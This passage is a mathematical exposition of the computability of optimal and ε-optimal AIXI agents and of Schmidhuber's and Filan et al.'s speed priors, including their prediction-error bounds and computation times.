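Allowing a loss of ε removes the extra level of the arithmetical hierarchy that comes from handling ties between actions. Leike and Hutter prove that if the value function is in Δn, there is also an ε-optimal policy in Δn.

In the example with program n, suppose γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. A reward of 1 that arrives k cycles from now adds 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ to the value, which is less than 0.01 once k reaches 22. The agent can run the program for 22 steps and, if the program hasn't halted, choose either action. If the program halts later, a wrong choice lowers the value by less than ε.

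If the values are only limit computable, a program can still settle on an action by switching only when another action's estimate is ahead by more than a margin δ. Once all estimates are within δ/4 of their limits, each further switch raises the true value of the chosen action by more than δ/2. Values cannot exceed 1, so the switching eventually stops, and the final action is at most δ worse than the best one. Leike and Hutter achieve the same effect by rounding the values to a grid.

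This gives an ε-optimal AIXI that is limit computable. In Leike's version of the theorem, such an agent exists for every prior whose weights a program can approach from below, not only for the weights 2^(−K). The result depends on the usual definition of an environment, in which a program approximates the probability of a whole string of percepts. If the program instead approximated the conditional probability of the next percept, the mixture would no longer be lower semicomputable.

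### How errors add up

A policy is ε-optimal if following it loses less than ε in total compared with optimal play. Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof bounds only the loss from a single imperfect choice followed by optimal play. The agent can go on making imperfect choices, and the proof doesn't bound their combined loss. The journal version and Leike's thesis repeat the proof without fixing this step.

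A simple example shows the gap. Let γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and let two buttons always give rewards of 0.99 and 0.69. Pressing the worse button once and the better one forever after has a value of

0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.96,

which is only 0.03 below the optimum of 0.99. The rule in the proof replaces each value by the lowest multiple of ε/2 = 0.05 that is less than 0.05 away from it. Both 0.99 and 0.96 become 0.95, which creates a tie. If ties go to the worse button, the agent presses it in every cycle and gets a value of 0.69. It loses 0.30, three times the permitted amount, although no single press costs more than 0.03.

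The theorem itself is correct, and a smaller tolerance repairs the proof. Let δₖ be the most that the choice in cycle k can lose if optimal play follows. Applying the recursive formula for value repeatedly gives

V∗(h) − V_π(h) ≤ δₜ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ)δₜ₊₁ + (Γₜ₊₂/Γₜ)δₜ₊₂ + …

Each ratio is at most 1, so if the tolerance in cycle t is ε·2^(−(t+1)), the losses from any cycle onwards sum to at most ε/2, whatever the discount function. A program can calculate these tolerances, so the policy stays at the same level of the hierarchy.

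Under geometric discounting, the ratios are γ, γ², γ³, ..., and a constant tolerance δ gives a total loss of at most δ/(1 − γ). The loss in the two-button example equals this bound, since 0.03/0.1 = 0.30. With γ = 0.9, a tolerance of ε/10 in every cycle therefore keeps the total loss within ε. It also takes much less computation than the shrinking tolerance, which would require the agent to look about 6.6 steps further ahead with each cycle.

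### The size of the search

Suppose a known environment has two actions and two possible percepts, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The agent may then lose 0.01 per step. Rewards more than k steps ahead carry 0.9ᵏ of the remaining weight, and this fraction first falls below 0.01 at k = 44. Each cycle multiplies the number of histories by four, so the search tree has 4⁴⁴ ≈ 3×10²⁶ histories. A computer that evaluates a billion histories per second would need about ten billion years to choose one action.

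Half the look-ahead is enough if the cut-off is the only source of error. Suppose the agent searches 22 steps ahead, acts, and searches 22 steps ahead again in the next cycle. The remaining 21 steps of its old plan are still available, and the extra step cannot bring a negative reward, so the new search finds a plan at least as good as the rest of the old one. The agent therefore gets at least the value that its first search found, which is within 0.9²² ≈ 0.098 of the optimum. A 22-step search covers 4²² histories, about 1.8×10¹³, and takes about five hours on the same computer.

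Rounding errors and wrong probability estimates can favour a bad action in every cycle, as in the example with the two buttons, so the tolerance of 0.01 per step cannot be relaxed in general for these errors.

The search is finite in both cases, so an ε-optimal policy for a known computable measure is computable. Under the discount weights 1/t², the search tree grows with the agent's age, but each search still ends.

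### Histories that end

In environments with missing probability, the level also depends on how one defines value. The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability that the history gets as far as that reward:

(1/Γₜ) × Σ over k ≥ t of Σ over eₜ…eₖ of γₖrₖ × ν(eₜ…eₖ | h, aₜ…aₖ)

The iterative definition, which Hutter used in his 2005 book, adds up the rewards to cycle m, multiplies the sum by the probability that the history gets as far as m, and then lets m grow:

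(1/Γₜ) × lim as m → ∞ of Σ over eₜ…e_m of (γₜrₜ + … + γ_m r_m) × ν(eₜ…e_m | h, aₜ…a_m)

Under the iterative definition, a reward counts only in histories that never end. The definition comes from minimax search, which evaluates complete lines of play in games such as chess.

Leike and Hutter show how much the two definitions can differ for a semimeasure with a choice between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, after which the world ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and the world continues forever without further reward. Here ε is a reward, not a tolerance. Let ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so that the first cycle carries a tenth of the total weight.

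| Action | Reward | What follows | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | The world ends | 0.1 | 0 |
| β | 0.01 | The world continues, with reward 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The recursive agent chooses α. The iterative agent chooses β and receives a hundredth of the reward that α gives. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the iterative agent can give up almost all the reward. Later rewards don't explain why it chooses to stay alive, because there are none. If the world had a 2% chance of continuing after α, again without reward, the iterative value of α would rise to 0.002 and the iterative agent would also choose α.

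Leike and Hutter leave open whether an agent should believe that its world can end. They prefer the recursive definition mainly because it makes optimal policies easier to compute. Under the iterative definition, a larger m can lower the numerator, because it removes the rewards from histories that end before m. The value is then only in Π2, so the same theorems as before put optimal policies in Δ4 and ε-optimal ones in Δ3. For a fixed finite lifetime, the extra level disappears, as Leike and Hutter showed in 2015.

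The extra level is needed, for example, in an environment where β earns 1 in every cycle t for which a suitable k exists, and the world ends at the first t for which there is none. Under the iterative definition, a million cycles of reward are worth nothing if the world ends in the next one, so the agent must answer a question of the form "for all t there exists k", which is in Π2. Under the recursive definition, the agent can ignore everything beyond the effective horizon.

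The measure mixture is not limit computable for the same reason.

The 2015 paper states most of its results for the iterative value and introduces the recursive value near the end. The journal version and the thesis put the recursive value first. They also swap the symbols V and W, which can confuse readers comparing the proofs.

### Why a small loss does not make AIXI computable

ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable once ties and endless histories are no longer a problem. Leike and Hutter prove that this result cannot be improved in general. For some universal machine, any policy that is always within 1/9 of the optimum solves a Σ1-hard problem. A program that followed such a policy could be used to decide whether any given program halts.

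The proof first builds an environment ν that behaves like ξ until the observations are a run of ones followed by a zero, which name a program. If the agent then takes α, it receives 1/2 in every later cycle. If it takes β, it receives 1 in every later cycle if the named program halts, and otherwise the environment never produces another percept. The new universal mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ

It is universal because it still contains ξ, and with it every environment in the class. The part ⅛ξ can favour either action, but by at most 1/8. If the program halts, β is therefore ahead of α by at least

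½ × 1 − ½ × ½ − ⅛ = ⅛

If it doesn't halt, α's value exceeds β's by at least 1/2 × 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8. Bayes' rule rescales the two weights to sum to one, which only widens the gap. A wrong choice therefore loses at least 1/8, which is more than 1/9, so the policy must always choose correctly.

In the earlier example of a known measure, the agent could ignore any program that ran for a long time, because each step took one cycle and discounting made late rewards almost worthless. In ν, no cycles pass while the named program runs, so the rewards that follow keep their full weight whether the program needs ten steps or 10¹⁰⁰. The agent therefore cannot use its effective horizon to decide when to stop waiting for the program. Speed priors are directly relevant here because they give less weight to programs that run longer.

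The table gives the levels for all three agents. The entries for AIMU assume computable discounting. Each hardness result holds for a particular environment or universal machine.

| Agent | Optimal, recursive value | ε-optimal, recursive value | Optimal, iterative value | ε-optimal, iterative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU (known measure) | Δ2 | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AINU (known semimeasure) | Δ3, Π2-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard | Δ4, Σ3-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |
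| AIXI (universal mixture) | Δ3, Σ1-hard | Δ2, Σ1-hard | Δ4, Π2-hard | Δ3, Π2-hard |

The most important contrast is between Δ1 and Δ2 in the column for ε-optimal policies under the recursive value. An agent that knows its computable environment can search to a fixed depth and act, certain of losing less than ε. An approximation to AIXI can keep improving its choice as it runs, but it cannot certify that the choice is within ε of optimal. For the machine in the 1/9 proof, every program that stops and acts loses more than 1/9 after some history.

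The results in the table show that AIXI is not limit computable only under the iterative value and for some universal machines, although the abstracts of both the conference paper and the journal version state the claim without these conditions. Under the recursive value, exactly optimal AIXI lies between Σ1-hard and Δ3. These bounds leave the question open, because a limit-computable policy can also be Σ1-hard. The Π2-hardness result doesn't settle it either, because it applies to AINU in a specially built environment.

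### Missing probability as ignorance

Both the two-action example and the 1/9 proof treat missing probability as a chance that the world ends. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. It may only mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore interpret a semimeasure as the set of all ordinary probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Each distribution in the set divides the missing probability among continuations in a different way.

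Wyeth and Hutter evaluate policies for an agent with such beliefs using the Choquet integral, a generalised expected value that here equals the lowest expected utility over the set. The agent chooses the policy that maximises this value.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation brings no further reward, just like death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that under these conditions the Choquet integral equals the recursive value. An agent that expects to die therefore behaves identically to one that knows nothing about the future but assumes the worst.

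The two interpretations come apart if 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

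Σ over t of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, because no smaller reward exists. Always taking action 2 then gives at least 1 in each cycle, plus an extra 1 with probability 2^(−t) in cycle t. This is worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, so action 2 is better.

If missing probability means death and every reward is negative, death is the best outcome because it stops the losses. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on such suicidal agents by Martin, Everitt and Hutter. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies for a measure unchanged, but it can change whether AIXI seeks or avoids death.

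Wyeth and Hutter also replace the sum of rewards by a general utility function on histories. They require it to be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. Discounting guarantees this for ordinary rewards. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent that first presses a button in cycle t receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. It should press the button at some point, but waiting one more cycle is always better.

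Suppose the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. If the environment is also lower semicomputable, then so is the optimal value under the ignorance interpretation. This can fail under the death interpretation, where missing probability means death, if some rewards are negative, because finding that a history continues may lower its estimated utility. The ignorance interpretation can therefore give a lower level in the hierarchy than the death interpretation.

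Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI. Leike and Hutter's proof requires only that the value be limit-computable, and the 1/9 bound still applies. Rewards in that proof are non-negative and may be 0, so the worst continuation after β again has value 0, and both interpretations give the same values. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest finding a principled way to normalise the missing probability instead.

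## Speed priors and how well they predict

The universal prior M weighs a program by its length alone, and the proof that even nearly optimal versions of AIXI are incomputable relies on this. A speed prior also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run, which makes the prior computable. The speed prior S_Kt predicts almost as well as M, provided that the probabilities behind the data are easy to compute. The older S_Fast has a comparable guarantee only for data without randomness.

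### Schmidhuber's argument against M

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which conflicts with the ordinary idea of simplicity. For example, a program of perhaps 5,000 bits could print a list of the best moves in a million chess positions, in a fixed order, by searching the whole game tree from every position. M therefore gives the list a probability of at least 2^(−5,000), while a typical string of the same length, about five million bits, gets roughly 2^(−5,000,000). The list is very simple by the standard of M, but no physical computer could produce it this way because there are some 10¹²⁰ possible games to search.

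Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, bases his alternative on the assumption that a machine generates all observations deterministically and, like any other machine, has limited resources. Data that take long to compute should then be rare. He therefore postulates that the total prior probability of all data that no method can compute within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, he supports this with the files on an ordinary computer. Most took microseconds to compute, a few took hours, and very few took days.

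The files are some evidence for a penalty on running time, but they don't establish the rate 1/t, and people chose the programs that made them partly for their speed. Assuming a deterministic machine is also a much stronger assumption than Solomonoff's, which requires only that a program can compute the probabilities and so allows true randomness. Schmidhuber accepts the consequences, predicting in the lecture that apparent randomness, for example in beta decay, will turn out to come from a fast pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random. He also predicts that large-scale universal quantum computers will not work well, because they would need too many computational resources.

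### The FAST procedure

Schmidhuber derived his prior from a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs and gives the shorter ones more time. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and writes down the outputs one after another. The first three phases look like this:

| Phase | Steps for each of the 2 one-bit programs | Steps for each of the 4 two-bit programs | Steps for each of the 8 three-bit programs | Total steps |
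|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 24 |

Every phase restarts all the programs and gives each twice as many steps as before. The repetition wastes little time, since all earlier phases together take less time than the current one. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the 2000 report in which Schmidhuber first described the prior, presents FAST as a modified Levin search. Levin search divides time among programs in the same way but stops when one of them solves a given problem, whereas FAST has no problem to solve and runs forever. FAST prints every computable string almost as quickly as the fastest program for that string, which is why Schmidhuber calls it the most efficient way of computing everything. A procedure that listed all strings in order of length would take about n·2ⁿ steps to reach a string of n ones.

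Let t(p, x) be the number of steps that program p takes to print x. The program prints x in phase i if t(p, x) is at most 2^(i−|p|), or in other words if

|p| + log₂ t(p, x) ≤ i.

The left-hand side is the Kt-cost of printing x with p. The lowest Kt-cost over all programs is the Kt complexity of x, or Levin complexity, written Kt(x). It resembles Kolmogorov complexity but adds one bit each time the running time doubles. FAST first prints x in phase Kt(x), rounded up.

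For large i, each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

S_Fast(x) = Σ over i ≥ 1 of 2^(−i) × Σ 2^(−|p|), where the inner sum is over programs p that print x in phase i.

As i grows, the inner sum approaches M(x), but no computable rule gives a phase by which it has reached it. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* concludes that using M is like choosing a phase of FAST at random while giving probability zero to every phase whose number a program could compute. Schmidhuber considers this unreasonable because the time a phase takes grows without limit.

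Schmidhuber's GUESS algorithm also produces S_Fast, using coin tosses. GUESS tosses a coin until it first lands heads. If this takes i tosses, a universal machine may run for 2^i steps. Whenever the machine reads a new program bit, GUESS chooses the bit by a coin toss and halves the time allowance. S_Fast(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Long programs are therefore penalized twice, because the coin is less likely to produce them and because each bit halves the time they have to run.

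### Two ways to charge for time

Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant with a simpler definition:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x), with the sum over programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its Kt-cost. Without the division by t(p, x), the formula would be that of M.

One can write S_Fast in almost the same form. Suppose p first prints x in phase i. It prints x again in every later phase, so its total contribution to S_Fast is

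2^(−|p|) × (2^(−i) + 2^(−i−1) + 2^(−i−2) + …) = 2^(−|p|) × 2 × 2^(−i).

Since i is the Kt-cost rounded up, 2 × 2^(−i) lies between one and two times 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x). Up to a factor between 1 and 2, therefore,

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

The only difference from S_Kt is that the program's length counts twice, which can reverse the order of two programs. Suppose program A has 10 bits and takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, while program B has 20 bits and takes 2⁵ = 32 steps.

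| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| S_Kt | 2^(−30) | 2^(−25) | 32 to 1 for B |
| S_Fast | 2^(−40) | 2^(−45) | 32 to 1 for A |

FAST reaches B's output in phase 25 and A's output in phase 30. B's five-phase lead is worth a factor of 2⁵ = 32, but in each phase that includes both programs, A counts 1,024 times as much as B. A program that is one bit shorter than another can take twice as long and have the same weight under S_Kt, and four times as long under S_Fast. Running time therefore has less influence, relative to length, under S_Fast than under S_Kt.

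Running time includes the time for all the data so far, so a program keeps losing weight as the data grow. Even a program that prints one symbol per step has a weight of only 2^(−|p|)/n under S_Kt after n symbols. Speed priors are therefore semimeasures, and they lose much more probability than M does. All strings of length n together have a probability of at most 1/n under S_Kt, so the probability that the data go on forever is zero. Schmidhuber likewise concludes from S_Fast that the history of the universe has at most an even chance of lasting into the next phase of FAST. The missing probability doesn't hinder a predictor that only has to compare the possible next symbols with each other.

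### What makes a prior a speed prior

Filan and colleagues give two properties of S_Fast that justify its name and prove that S_Kt shares them. One is Schmidhuber's postulate, which for S_Kt means that the total probability of all strings that no program can print within t steps is at most 1/t. The proof uses the strings of this kind whose proper prefixes can all be printed within t steps. Any program for such a string takes more than t steps, so it contributes less than 2^(−|p|)/t. None of these strings is a prefix of another, so a sequence of coin flips can start with at most one of their programs, and the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all the programs is at most 1. M lacks this property. A hundred-bit program that prints ones forever contributes 2^(−100) to M however long it has been running.

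The other property is that only fast programs matter in the long run. Suppose some program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, and let g be a function that grows faster than f. All programs that take at least g(n) steps contribute at most 1/g(n) to S_Kt, while p alone contributes at least 2^(−|p|)/f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' contribution to that of p is therefore at most

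2^(|p|) × f(n)/g(n),

which tends to 0. How soon this happens depends on how slow the slow programs are. If p has 100 bits and takes n steps, programs that take 2ⁿ steps are already negligible at n = 120, where the ratio is about 0.0001. For programs that take n² steps, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰/n, so it excludes nothing until n exceeds 10³⁰.

Filan and colleagues knew of no other priors with both properties, but dividing each term by t² instead of t gives another, because both proofs still work. The properties therefore don't determine how heavily a prior should penalise running time.

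Speed priors also answer Schmidhuber's objection to M only in part. The program that prints the list of chess moves takes about 10¹²⁶ steps, so S_Kt gives it 10¹²⁶ times less weight than M does, a penalty of only 419 bits. Its Kt value is about 5,419 bits, compared with about five million for a program that simply contains the list. S_Kt therefore also counts the list as simple, even though the list takes very long to compute unless there is a much cleverer way to play chess. The time penalty effectively rules out only programs that run much longer still, such as one of 100 bits that takes 2^(2^1000) steps. Leaving out such programs causes very little error when computing a speed prior, but they have to be included when computing M.

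### Errors on deterministic data

Schmidhuber had already bounded the loss from predicting with S_Fast, but only for data from a source that resembles S_Fast, such as one that uses another computer or a less efficient program. Filan and colleagues asked how well the priors predict data from an ordinary source.

They show that if some program prints a sequence in polynomial time (in at most n², n³ or some other fixed power of n steps, up to a constant factor), both priors make at most on the order of log n errors in the first n symbols. Their proof uses a general theorem about loss, but for binary data a simple count gives the same result. Suppose the predictor always names the symbol that its prior makes more likely. Whenever it is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability that the prior gives to the data. After k errors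 this probability is at most 2^(−k). But S_Kt gives the data at least 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x), and therefore

k ≤ |p| + log₂ t(p, x).

The number of errors is at most the Kt complexity of the data. The same count gives |p| for M and 2|p| + log₂ t(p, x) for S_Fast. For a sequence that a 100-bit program prints in n² steps, the bounds are as follows:

| Prior | Bound on errors | First million symbols | First billion symbols |
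|---|---|---|---|
| M | \|p\| | 100 | 100 |
| S_Kt | \|p\| + 2 log₂ n | 139 | 159 |
| S_Fast | 2\|p\| + 2 log₂ n | 239 | 259 |

Prediction errors eventually stop with the universal prior M but may continue with a speed prior. Even then, the bound on their number rises by fewer than seven each time the data become ten times as long.

The bound can still be useful when a sequence takes more than polynomial time to compute. If the fastest program takes 2^√n steps to output n symbols, S_Kt makes at most 1,100 errors in the first million. If every program for the sequence takes 2ⁿ steps or more, the bound exceeds n and guarantees nothing. M still makes at most 100 errors on such a sequence if it has a 100-bit program.

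### Errors on random data

When data are drawn at random from a probability measure μ, no predictor can avoid all errors. Filan and colleagues therefore compare S_Kt with an informed predictor that knows μ. At each step, each predictor chooses the symbol that minimises its expected loss. The loss is between 0 and 1 and depends on the chosen symbol and the actual one. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the total loss is the number of errors.

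The result covers every measure μ that is estimable in polynomial time. This means that a program can calculate, in polynomial time and as an exact fraction, a number that is within a constant factor of μ(x). Let L be the informed predictor's expected loss over the first n symbols. The expected loss of the S_Kt predictor is higher by at most

2D + 2√(LD), where D grows no faster than log n.

D is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between μ and S_Kt, which is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S_Kt(x)), where x is the first n symbols. It measures how much less probability S_Kt gives to the data than the true measure μ does.

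If a coin shows 1 in 90% of tosses and D is 50 after a million tosses, the informed predictor always predicts 1 and makes about 100,000 errors. Under the bound, the S_Kt predictor makes at most about 4,600 more, or fewer than five per thousand tosses. If the data were deterministic, L would be 0 and the bound would be 100 errors in total.

The proof has to show that S_Kt never gives the data much less probability than μ does. For simplicity, suppose a program can compute μ exactly. Filan and colleagues build a machine that turns coin flips into data with the distribution μ. The machine reads its input bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and it assigns to each string x an interval of length μ(x). As soon as the digits so far guarantee that the number will fall in the interval for x, it prints x. Likely strings have long intervals, which take few digits to reach. Every interval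 contains a binary interval (the set of all numbers that begin with some given digits) at least a quarter as long, so x has a program on this machine of at most

log₂(1/μ(x)) + 2 bits.

The machine calculates only about 2n probabilities, each in polynomial time. A universal machine can simulate it with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. So S_Kt(x) is roughly at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, whose logarithm grows like log n.

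For M, D stays below a constant however long the data become, because M(x) is at least a constant times μ(x). The bound for S_Kt is thus worse by a logarithmic factor. Since L is at most n, the excess loss is at most of the order of √(n log n) for S_Kt and √n for M, so the average excess per symbol tends to 0 in both cases. The guarantee for S_Kt is weaker mainly because it covers only measures that are estimable in polynomial time, whereas M's covers all computable measures. The constants hidden in "of the order of log n" also depend on μ, so the theorem gives no single figure for how soon S_Kt predicts well.

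### Where the proof fails for S_Fast

S_Fast counts the length of a program twice, so the same argument gives only

S_Fast(x) ≥ μ(x)² / (a polynomial in n).

For deterministic data this makes little difference, because μ(x) and μ(x)² are both 1. For random data, the extra factor of μ(x) adds the entropy of the data to the bound on D, and entropy usually grows in proportion to n. A million tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a million bits, which adds about 693,000 to the bound on D. The bound then allows more errors than there are tosses.

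A guarantee with an exponentially small factor is useless in general. Filan and colleagues illustrate this with the uniform measure, which gives every string x of n bits the probability 2^(−n). That probability is at least 2^(−n) × μ(x) for every measure μ, yet a predictor that uses the uniform measure never learns.

The low probabilities come from S_Fast itself and not from the proof, because almost all strings of n random bits have no program much shorter than n bits and so get only about 2^(−2n). But this doesn't show that S_Fast predicts them badly. If each further toss divides the probability by four, S_Fast gives each of the two continuations about 1/4, and the other half of the probability is missing. D counts the missing half as a fault, although S_Fast still treats the two continuations as equally likely, which is correct for a fair coin.

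S_Fast could lead to poor predictions for a biased coin. The following calculation is not from the paper and considers only programs of the kind used in the proof above. For a coin that shows 1 in 90% of tosses, S_Fast would give the continuations 1 and 0 weights near 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.1² = 0.01, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. A predictor that names the likelier symbol would still predict 1 every time. But suppose the loss is 1 for missing a 0 and only 0.05 for missing a 1. The informed predictor then always predicts 0 and loses 0.045 per toss on average. A predictor using S_Fast would always predict 1, because at odds of 81 to 1 the expected loss from doing so appears to be only 0.012 per toss, when it is really 0.1. Its excess loss over the informed predictor would grow in proportion to n, which is far more than the bound for S_Kt allows.

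Other programs also contribute to S_Fast, so this is not a proof. It does agree with Filan and colleagues, who suspect their result for random data is false for S_Fast but leave the question open. The abstract in the conference proceedings describes the predictive properties of S_Fast as entirely open, but the longer version of the paper includes the theorem for deterministic sequences.

If Schmidhuber is right that the world contains no true randomness, the deterministic theorem covers everything S_Fast has to predict, but this may not help much in practice. Suppose the noise in some data comes from a pseudorandom generator whose shortest program, including its starting values, has a million bits. The bound then permits two million errors before S_Fast has to predict the noise correctly. Until then, the predictor has to treat the noise as random and assign accurate probabilities to it.

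### Limits fixed in advance

An older approach limits running time from the start. *Prediction of Stochastic Sequences* (Vovk, 1989) studied how to estimate the probability that the next bit is 1 when the mechanism behind the sequence is sufficiently simple. Filan and colleagues describe the result using two functions, α and γ. A measure counts as simple if a universal machine can calculate the probability of any string of length n in at most γ(n) steps while reading at most α(n) bits of a program. The program may be infinitely long, so the description of the measure can become more detailed as the data grow.

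If α is logarithmic and γ is polynomial, and a program can compute both in polynomial time, a single measure can predict the data from every measure within these limits. But the user has to choose the limits before seeing any data. If γ(n) = n³ and the true probabilities take n⁴ steps to calculate, Vovk's theorem does not apply. The guarantee for S_Kt holds for every polynomial at once, so the user doesn't have to choose limits, and Filan and colleagues therefore regard it as more general.

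*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) replaces Schmidhuber's prior with a version that uses only programs of a fixed length, so that a computer can evaluate it in full. According to the paper, this version is not guaranteed to converge to the original prior.

Vovk's approach has one clear advantage over S_Kt in that his predictor is computable in polynomial time. No prior that predicts every polynomial-time sequence can have this property, because the construction that defeats a computable version of M also works with polynomial time in place of computability.

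## How long speed priors take to compute

A speed prior is computable because a program can bound how much the programs it has not yet tried could add to a string's probability. Computing S_Fast takes time exponential in the length of the string. The published method for S_Kt, which has the better prediction guarantee, takes doubly exponential time. Random sampling removes much of this difference, but no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior.

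### When the calculation can stop

FAST gives no computable stopping point for M(x), because a ten-bit program that first prints x in phase 10¹⁰⁰ still adds 2^(−10), about 0.001.

Under a speed prior, programs that take a long time to print x add little to its prior probability. For example, a ten-bit program that needs a billion steps adds only about 10^(−12) to S_Kt(x). After k phases, the contributions not yet counted total at most a bound that shrinks to 0 as k grows. The true value lies between the sum so far and that sum plus the bound, so the algorithm can stop once the bound is at most ε times the sum so far. Its answer is then within a fraction ε of the true value. The error has to be relative because long strings have tiny prior probabilities, and predictions depend on ratios between them.

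In phase i, FAST spends 2^i steps on the programs of each length from 1 to i, which makes i·2^i steps. The first k phases together take

2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2 steps.

The running time of each prior then depends on how many phases it needs.

### Why S_Kt needs more phases

For S_Fast, phase i has weight 2^(−i), and the programs that print x in that phase contribute at most 1 times this weight. All phases after phase k therefore add at most

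2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + … = 2^(−k).

This remainder has to be small compared with S_Fast(x). Every string of n bits has a program that contains the string and copies it out. Since S_Fast counts length twice, this program gives the string a probability of at least 2^(−2n) divided by a polynomial in n. About 2n phases are therefore enough, plus a few more for the polynomial and for ε, so the number of steps grows roughly like 4ⁿ.

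For S_Kt, Filan and colleagues divide the programs that k phases have missed into two groups. Some take more than 2^k steps, and together they add at most 2^(−k). The others are longer than k bits, and because the machine needs at least one step to read each bit, each takes at least k + 1 steps. Together they add at most 1/(k + 1).

This second bound shrinks very slowly. There can be up to 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, and S_Kt gives each a weight of at most 2^(−k−1)/(k + 1). The number of programs can therefore cancel the length penalty, leaving only the factor of 1/(k + 1) from the time it takes to read them. S_Fast penalizes length a second time, and this extra factor of 2^(−k−1) makes long programs negligible.

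| Phases k | Steps in total | Most that S_Fast can still gain | Most that S_Kt can still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,538 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 39,845,890 | 10^(−6) | 0.05 |
| 40 | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10^(−13) | 0.02 |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10³² | 8 × 10^(−31) | 0.01 |

Since S_Kt(x) may be as small as 2^(−n) divided by a polynomial, the number of phases has to grow like 2ⁿ, and the number of steps is exponential in the number of phases. With ε = 0.1 and polynomial factors ignored, S_Fast needs 24 phases and about 770 million steps for a ten-bit string. S_Kt needs about 10,000 phases, and its number of steps has about 3,000 digits. For a twenty-bit string, S_Fast needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, and the number of steps for S_Kt has about three million digits.

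### A sequence that defeats any fast approximation

Suppose a polynomial-time program approximated one of these priors to within a fraction ε. Filan and colleagues use this program to build a sequence, as in the proofs for M and AIXI. At each step they run it on both possible continuations and append the symbol with the lower estimate, or 1 if there is a tie. The sequence is then also computable in polynomial time, so a predictor based on the prior should make only on the order of log n errors in the first n symbols. But a predictor that predicts the symbol with the higher estimate, or 0 if there is a tie, is wrong every time.

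The theorem is stated for every ε > 0, but it fails at ε = 1, where the constant 0 counts as an approximation and a program can print it quickly. The paper's proof for S_Fast also requires ε < 1/2. A direct counting argument, which is not in the paper, proves the theorem for both priors and every ε < 1.

If the appended symbol has the lower estimate, its true probability can be larger than that of the other symbol by a factor of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). The two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the appended symbol has a probability of at most (1 + ε)/2. The prior therefore gives the first n symbols at most ((1 + ε)/2)ⁿ. But if a program p prints them in t(n) steps, S_Kt gives them at least 2^(−|p|)/t(n). Hence

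t(n) ≥ 2^(−|p|) × (2/(1 + ε))ⁿ,

and for S_Fast the same holds with 2|p| in place of |p|. With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side grows by a factor of 1.8 with every symbol. Nearly all of the time t(n) goes into running the approximation, so the approximation itself must take exponential time. (Simulating it on the universal machine may slow it down polynomially, which changes the base of the exponential but nothing else.)

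Filan and colleagues rule out only polynomial time and leave open how to narrow the gap to their upper bounds. By this count, exponential time is necessary and sufficient for S_Fast, with only the base uncertain. For S_Kt, exponential time is necessary, but the published method takes doubly exponential time.

A remark in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains why the count works. A deterministic program that runs in much less than exponential time can't print long strings of high Kt complexity, because its length and running time already give those strings a low Kt-cost. The sequence above has high Kt complexity, so it must take a long time to compute.

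Brute-force search finds Kt(x) itself in exponential time, but no one has proved that polynomial time is insufficient, which the survey describes as a notorious open problem. The lower-bound argument for the priors uses the fact that the prior probabilities of x0 and x1 can't both be more than half that of x, so a program that computes them can always find a continuation that lowers the prior substantially. No similar rule is known for Kt, which depends only on the best program, so the argument doesn't carry over.

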